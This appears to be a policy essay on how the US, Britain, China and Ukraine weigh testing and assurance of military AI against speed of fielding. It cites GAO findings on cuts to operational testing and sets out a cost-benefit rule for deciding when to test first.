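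This view is practical only if a programme can meet the standard for "adequate" evidence. Demanding proof of a failure rate below one in a million would in effect ban the function, because no programme could fly enough trials. A more reasonable standard is that the weapon makes serious errors no more often than trained crews do in the same conditions. While the service waits for that evidence, engineers can still build the weapon and testers can try it on a range, so that the service can use it soon after the evidence is good enough.

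An enemy may not wait for testing to finish, though. If jamming cuts the link between drones and their operators, a force whose drones need human approval may have no working drones. This risk is greater for a country under invasion than for one preparing for a war that may never come. But it is mainly a reason to start testing drones that can operate without approval early, because a force under that much pressure will field whatever it has.

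### Where the three views part

A person can consistently hold each of the three views about a different system. People arguing about one system usually disagree about how much harm a delay would do, how many problems testing can find, and whether anyone can reverse a failure.

| Use of AI | Cost of delay | What tests can find | Can people reverse a failure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising maintenance records | Some wasted staff time | Most errors, because testers can check the summaries against the records | Usually, by inspecting the vehicle again |
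| Flagging vehicles for reconnaissance | High in war, low in peacetime | Most errors in known terrain, but not new kinds of decoy | Often, with a second look, though a missed column may attack first |
| Attacking vehicles without an operator | Very high if the enemy jams all links | The same errors, but testers must rule out much rarer ones | No |

The January strategy largely settles the first of these questions in advance. It requires officials to weigh risks as if the country were at war, and so to treat delay as a serious harm for every system, including those that no unit will take into combat for years.

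The Patriot losses show that finding a fault in tests does not help if the fault is left in place. Many exercises had revealed the poor identification signal before the war, but nobody had fixed it.

How easily a military can stop using a system depends on its organisation as well as the technology. A technician can switch off planning software in minutes, but if staffs have forgotten how to plan without it, a commander may keep using it even after someone finds a serious fault.

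### What the United States has ordered and what it has paid for

The January strategy promotes speed through deadlines, named leaders and monthly progress reports. When the department buys models, it is to treat suppliers' ability to get new ones into use within 30 days of release as a primary criterion. A Barrier Removal Board meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute.

Officials are also to eliminate "blockers" in a list of areas that includes test and evaluation and certification. This could mean obstacles that hold up testing, or testing itself as an obstacle. The list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which suggests the second meaning. According to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said in a speech that the department now treats barriers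 in these areas as "operational risks".

Congress created the operational-test office, DOT&E, by law, so the board cannot waive the office's legal duties. But the rule that testers must evaluate how people and AI work together comes from a department manual, so the board could presumably waive it for a particular system. The strategy does not require the board to publish its waivers.

Five months later, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave assurance more attention and also ordered the revision of Directive 3000.09. Assurance is one of the memorandum's four pillars, along with adoption, adaptation of commercial technology, and accountability. The memorandum requires agencies to make sure their AI is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and to test it rigorously.

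All four of those terms describe the machine. Controllability comes closest to covering the team, because it means that people can monitor and correct the system, but a system can meet that definition while its operators accept most of its errors. Much of the assurance pillar also addresses a separate risk, that a supplier might disable or alter an AI system that troops depend on. Commanders have good reason to want a guarantee against this, but a guarantee that the system will be available does not show that they should rely on it.

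The memorandum gave officials 120 days, until 3 October 2026, to submit common methods for testing national-security AI. Officials do not appear to have published any by early December. They may still have met the deadline, because they had to send the methods to White House advisers first and publish them only "where appropriate". In October the NSA (2026), the US signals-intelligence agency, joined other agencies in issuing advice on incidents involving "super intelligence". That advice covers what to do when something goes wrong, so it does not provide the common testing methods.

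Two other orders could help human-machine teams. One calls for a training curriculum on what current AI can and cannot do, and the other for a plan that should include an AI test range, if Congress provides the money. In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, experts at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, point out that a standard is only as good as the means to verify it. They list independent evaluation, standard test methods, a dedicated range and skilled staff among those means.

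#### The cuts to operational testing

The department has been reducing some of those means. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered DOT&E to drop functions not required by law and cut staff. He estimated that this would save $300 million a year and argued that redundant work in the office was slowing the fielding of the best systems, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). *Behemoth Golden Dome may face lackluster scrutiny in Trump's Pentagon* (Albon, 2025) cites unnamed sources who said that the office's plans to oversee testing of Golden Dome, a proposed US missile defence, had helped to trigger the order.

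The most recent public figures on American means of assurance come mainly from two GAO reports published in June and October 2026.

| Means of assurance | Earlier level or plan | Latest public figure |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian posts at DOT&E | 126, of which 106 were filled | 30 |
| Weapon programmes on its oversight list | 265 | 173 |
| Fast-track programmes on that list | Roughly 110 under way | 15 |
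| Responsible AI posts | 10 authorised | 3 filled |
| Lines of work in the responsible AI plan | 64 | 35 finished |

DOT&E had about two programmes on its list for every civilian post, including administrative posts, before the cuts and has nearly six now. The office's programme assessors told GAO that they had received more programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both. They also feared that weapons would reach troops with undocumented faults.

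The fastest programmes get the least oversight. The department's "middle tier" of acquisition lets programmes skip some of the usual steps. *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (Scanlon, 2026) reports that DOT&E received $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 specifically to watch more of these programmes, but by February 2026 it was overseeing only about one in seven. DOT&E's assessors also worry that the services could choose the middle tier to avoid operational tests.

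Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* notes that GAO found a risk of defective weapons reaching units, but no confirmed case. That is weak reassurance, because an office with fewer testers will find fewer faults. GAO also found that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes. Some programmes left the list because they had finished testing or because the department had cancelled or merged them, but the list had stayed between 237 and 266 programmes from fiscal 2021 to 2024, so ordinary turnover does not explain the drop.

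Congress has objected, so far with little visible effect. A law for fiscal 2026 requires the department to request enough money for DOT&E to do its job. In an August letter, Democratic lawmakers argued that the department was not meeting this requirement and had never provided an analysis to justify the cuts (Office of Senator Warren, 2026). By June, DOT&E had already begun analysing its workforce and workload in response to a congressional inquiry.

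The lawmakers also complained that the office had removed all its unclassified annual reports from its website, a step Terrill (2026) describes in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*. The argument for speed does not apply to this decision, because removing old reports does not get weapons to units any sooner.

#### The responsible AI staff

Oliverio's *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the Responsible AI Division had filled three of its ten authorised posts. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) adds that officials thought they were unlikely to fill the rest during a restructuring. The council that coordinates responsible AI work across the department did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and had no charter setting out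 its duties.

GAO also asked ten services and agencies about one use of AI each. Four respondents said no requirement for their system matched the department's responsible AI principles. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's output after deployment. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a blog summary of the findings, reports that a Marine Corps respondent said the responsible AI tools were not available on classified networks, and that an Air Force respondent said suppliers' models revealed too little about their data and algorithms.

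Ten cases cannot represent the 378 uses of AI that the department had counted by February 2026, and GAO conducted the survey in mid-2025. The services also do most of the assessment work and the division mainly supplies guidance, so its three staff members do not have to assess all 378 systems. The vacancies are still hard to defend on the department's own reasoning, since it created these posts to speed up adoption. The department has accepted GAO's recommendations to give the council a charter and address the staff shortage, but GAO still listed both as open in late October.

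Andrew Mapes, a senior official in the department's AI office, describes the reorganisation more positively. The department moved the office under its research chief in August 2025, and Mapes says in Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) that this has helped the office concentrate on delivering AI and move more quickly. That may well be true, but faster delivery gives the assurance staff more to assess.

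New organisations meant to speed up capability development are meanwhile being given firm deadlines. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes plans for a headquarters under a four-star officer that would bring together the military's scattered drone programmes. It is due to reach initial operational capability by 1 October 2027. The milestones Vincent reports cover career fields, legal powers and the choice of a commander, but not testing. The command could press hard for assurance, since it will have to deal with the faults of whatever it buys. Its planners should give it a test organisation now, while they are still deciding its structure.

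### Britain, China and Ukraine

Three weeks after the American strategy, the UK Ministry of Defence updated *Test and Evaluation (T&E)*, which takes a very different view of testing. The ministry describes a shift from testing performance to "coaching it", and wants people to see testing as "help, not hindrance". Traditionally, testers check whether a system meets a standard before the service accepts it. Under the British concept, they would also explore how to get the most out of the system throughout its life. For the vehicle-recognition software, a traditional test might establish that it meets the standard over desert by day. Under the new concept, testers would also tell drone crews which altitude gives the best results and which camouflage to watch for.

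The ministry gives practical reasons for the change. Satellites can now watch its test ranges, and live tests cannot usefully represent an advanced enemy's systems. Some software may need changes within minutes or hours, and such frequent updates could exceed the capacity of the ministry's test facilities. The ministry plans to combine simulation, range tests and measurements from equipment in the field, with common rules for sharing the data.

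This approach is a better starting point than treating tests as a barrier, because it gives commanders a reason to want them. But the document consists mostly of intentions, without budgets, staff numbers or dates, so outsiders cannot check progress as they can in Washington, where they can count vacant posts. It also does not explain how to test operators together with AI. A tester who has coached a project for a year may find it hard to fail it, so the ministry still needs separate reviewers who can refuse approval.

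American and British officials partly justify fast development by pointing to their rivals. In NSPM-11, the White House asserts, without giving evidence, that competitors use military AI with little regard for human oversight. The Ministry of Defence, also without giving evidence, expects adversaries to tolerate more safety and ethical risk in their tests than Britain would.

Public evidence about China is mixed and does not establish that it gains speed by skipping tests. In a 2021 position paper for a United Nations conference on weapons, China called for keeping weapon systems under human control. For *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University reviewed dozens of Chinese-language journal articles and found Chinese defence experts worried about poor data, inadequate testing and AI that is not trustworthy enough for war. These articles show experts' views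 rather than the armed forces' practices, and China publishes no audits like GAO's. Its armed forces may also have commanders who cannot judge what they have bought.

Ukraine is a better example of early fielding, because it has been fighting a full-scale invasion since 2022 and a month's delay means more deaths. In July 2025 its state defence-technology organisation, Brave1, began inviting foreign manufacturers to send new weapons for trial at the front. The manufacturers train Ukrainian soldiers, often online, and receive reports on how the weapons performed. These trials produce better evidence about jamming and enemy tactics than any test range can.

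Many of the weapons Ukraine has fielded early are cheap drones, and a failure usually means one lost drone and one missed target. Front-line reports also rarely show how many targets a system overlooked. Ukraine's experience supports early fielding of such systems in a war for survival, but it gives much less support for early fielding, in peacetime, of software that suggests targets to a whole command.

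| State | Stated priority | Visible means of assurance | How well outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Speed first, with assurance as one pillar of policy | Detailed rules, but far fewer central testers | Fairly well, through GAO and Congress |
| Britain | Evaluation as a source of advantage | Plans for ranges, data and simulation | Poorly, because the plans set few measurable targets |
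| China | Human control of weapons | Little public information | Hardly at all |
| Ukraine | Rapid adaptation in war | Trials at the front | Partly, because manufacturers receive most of the results |

### A rule for deciding when to test first

Officials can compare the value of a test with its cost. Let p be the chance that the system has a serious defect, d the chance that the test finds it, and L the loss that finding it would avoid. Let C be the cost of the test, D the cost of each month's delay and T the number of months. Officials should test first when

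p × d × L > C + D × T.

Suppose there is a 20% chance of a serious defect, a test has a 70% chance of finding it, and finding it would avoid a loss of 100, measured in the same unit as the other costs. The expected benefit of testing is 0.2 × 0.7 × 100 = 14. The test takes three months and costs 3 to run. If each month's delay costs 2, the total cost is 3 + 6 = 9, and the service should test first. If each month's delay costs 5, the total is 3 + 15 = 18, and the service should not hold everything back for this test. Testing breaks even when each month's delay costs about 3.7.

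Failing the rule does not mean that the service should field the system everywhere at once. It can start with a limited use, such as reconnaissance over open desert, and test the system for wider use at the same time. Suppose the limited use provides 60% of the benefit of full use, and a defect would cost 20 there instead of 100. The expected cost of each plan is then:

| Plan | If a month's delay costs 2 | If a month's delay costs 5 |
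|---|---|---|
| Field everywhere now | 20 | 20 |
| Test for three months, then field | 15 | 24 |
| Limited use now, with the test alongside | 15.4 | 19 |

The total of 19 for staged fielding consists of 3 for the test, 6 for the benefit still delayed, 4 for possible harm in limited use, and 6 for a defect that the test fails to find. Staged fielding is slightly better than the other plans when losses from delay are high. Its advantage grows if the unit learns from limited use. If the test and the unit's records together have an 85% chance of finding the defect, the total falls from 19 to 16. If nobody keeps records, the unit takes the extra risk but learns little from it.

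Officials should also ask whether a shorter test would do. A defect that appears on one flight in 20 has about a 71% chance of showing up in 24 flights, which fits the three-month test above. A one-month test of eight flights would have a 34% chance of revealing it. The shorter test would have a benefit of 6.7 and a cost of 6 (1 for the test and 5 for the delay), so it is just worth doing even in the urgent case. Testing real operators with planted errors for a few days would often be worth doing too, because bad habits such as accepting most false flags show up quickly.

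### What the rule leaves out

The calculation looks more precise than it is, because nobody knows the true chance of a defect before testing. If that chance is 10%, the benefit is 7 and the test fails the rule even when delay does little harm. If it is 40%, the benefit is 28 and the test satisfies the rule even when delay does considerable harm. The people who provide these estimates also have interests, so a programme manager may understate the chance of a defect and a test organisation may overstate it. It seems sensible to get the estimate of harm from delay from the commanders who need the system, and the chance of a defect from reviewers outside the programme.

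The rule also assumes that someone will fix whatever the test finds. If the service acts on only half of its testers' findings, the benefit falls from 14 to 7, which no longer justifies the 9 lost by testing. Officials who regularly ignore test results can then be right that testing wastes time, but only because they ignore the results.

Lost confidence can justify a test that otherwise seems too expensive. Suppose delay costs 5 a month, so the three-month test costs 18. If the defect causes a disaster, commanders may also switch the system off for six months while investigators look for the cause. The service then loses six months of benefit, worth 30, which raises the total loss from 100 to 130. The benefit of testing becomes 0.2 × 0.7 × 130 = 18.2, slightly more than its cost. This leaves out any damage to confidence in other systems, to relations with allies and to public support, which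 is harder to quantify.

Comparing total benefits with total harms hides how they are distributed. The army that fields a system early gets most of the advantage, while the system's mistakes may kill civilians in another country who had no say in the decision. The law of war also requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, even when the expected benefits of fielding a system sooner outweigh the expected harms.

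Because the rule uses an average, it also counts 100 small mishaps spread over a year the same as one strike that starts a wider war, if each adds up to a loss of 100. A country can correct its course after the first few mishaps but may have no chance to do so after the strike. For functions whose failures are irreversible, officials should therefore require evidence that meets a fixed standard and use the rule only to decide how much to spend on getting that evidence sooner.

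### What to fund early

Much of the conflict between assurance and speed comes from preparing for tests too late. If the range, the images and the trained operators are ready when the system arrives, the three-month test might take one month. With delay at 5 a month, the test's total cost would fall from 18 to 8, well below the benefit of 14, so the service could test first even in the urgent case. It cannot prepare at short notice, because building ranges, collecting data and training specialists take years.

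Test ranges need funding early because they require land, transmitters, targets and safety permissions. They also need protection from satellite observation, which affects where planners put them and what they build under cover. Existing equipment can be as important as new sites. The US Navy has a crewless ship that testers can fire missiles at without endangering sailors, and GAO has urged the Navy to decide whether to keep this capability. If the Navy lets it lapse, tests of close-range defences will become less realistic or more dangerous.

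Data cost the least to secure early and are among the hardest things to recover later. When DOT&E's support contract stopped in 2025, its staff had trouble accessing test data for about two months because a contractor managed the central collection. GAO has suggested that Congress consider whether the department needs its own repository. For human-machine teams, the repository should hold operators' decisions as well as images and flags. Contracts should give the government the right to keep and reuse all of these data, since a supplier has little reason to grant that right after the sale.

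One of the January strategy's seven leading projects, Ender's Foundry, is meant to speed up AI-enabled simulation and connect it with development and operations. This could make many live trials unnecessary if part of the budget pays for flights that check the simulation against reality. If each programme buys its own simulations, they may not work together, which is one reason GAO asked the Navy for a single plan for its digital test facilities.

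Experienced testers take the longest to replace. A service can authorise 30 new posts in a day, but a tester may need a decade of practice to understand electronic warfare, machine learning and how operators behave under pressure. Testers also need enough contact with front-line units to know how people will really use a system. GAO recommended that the Navy consistently include organisations representing those units in its test planning, but the Navy did not agree.

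Independent reviewers cost less than test ranges, but their funding needs to come from a source that the programmes under review do not control. They also need security clearances, secure rooms and direct access to the raw data. Cuts to secure workspace have already made it harder for DOT&E to oversee classified programmes, which outsiders are least able to check. If a service appoints its reviewers when a project begins, they can agree what evidence will count before anyone has seen a result, and they need not delay the system at the end while they learn how it works.
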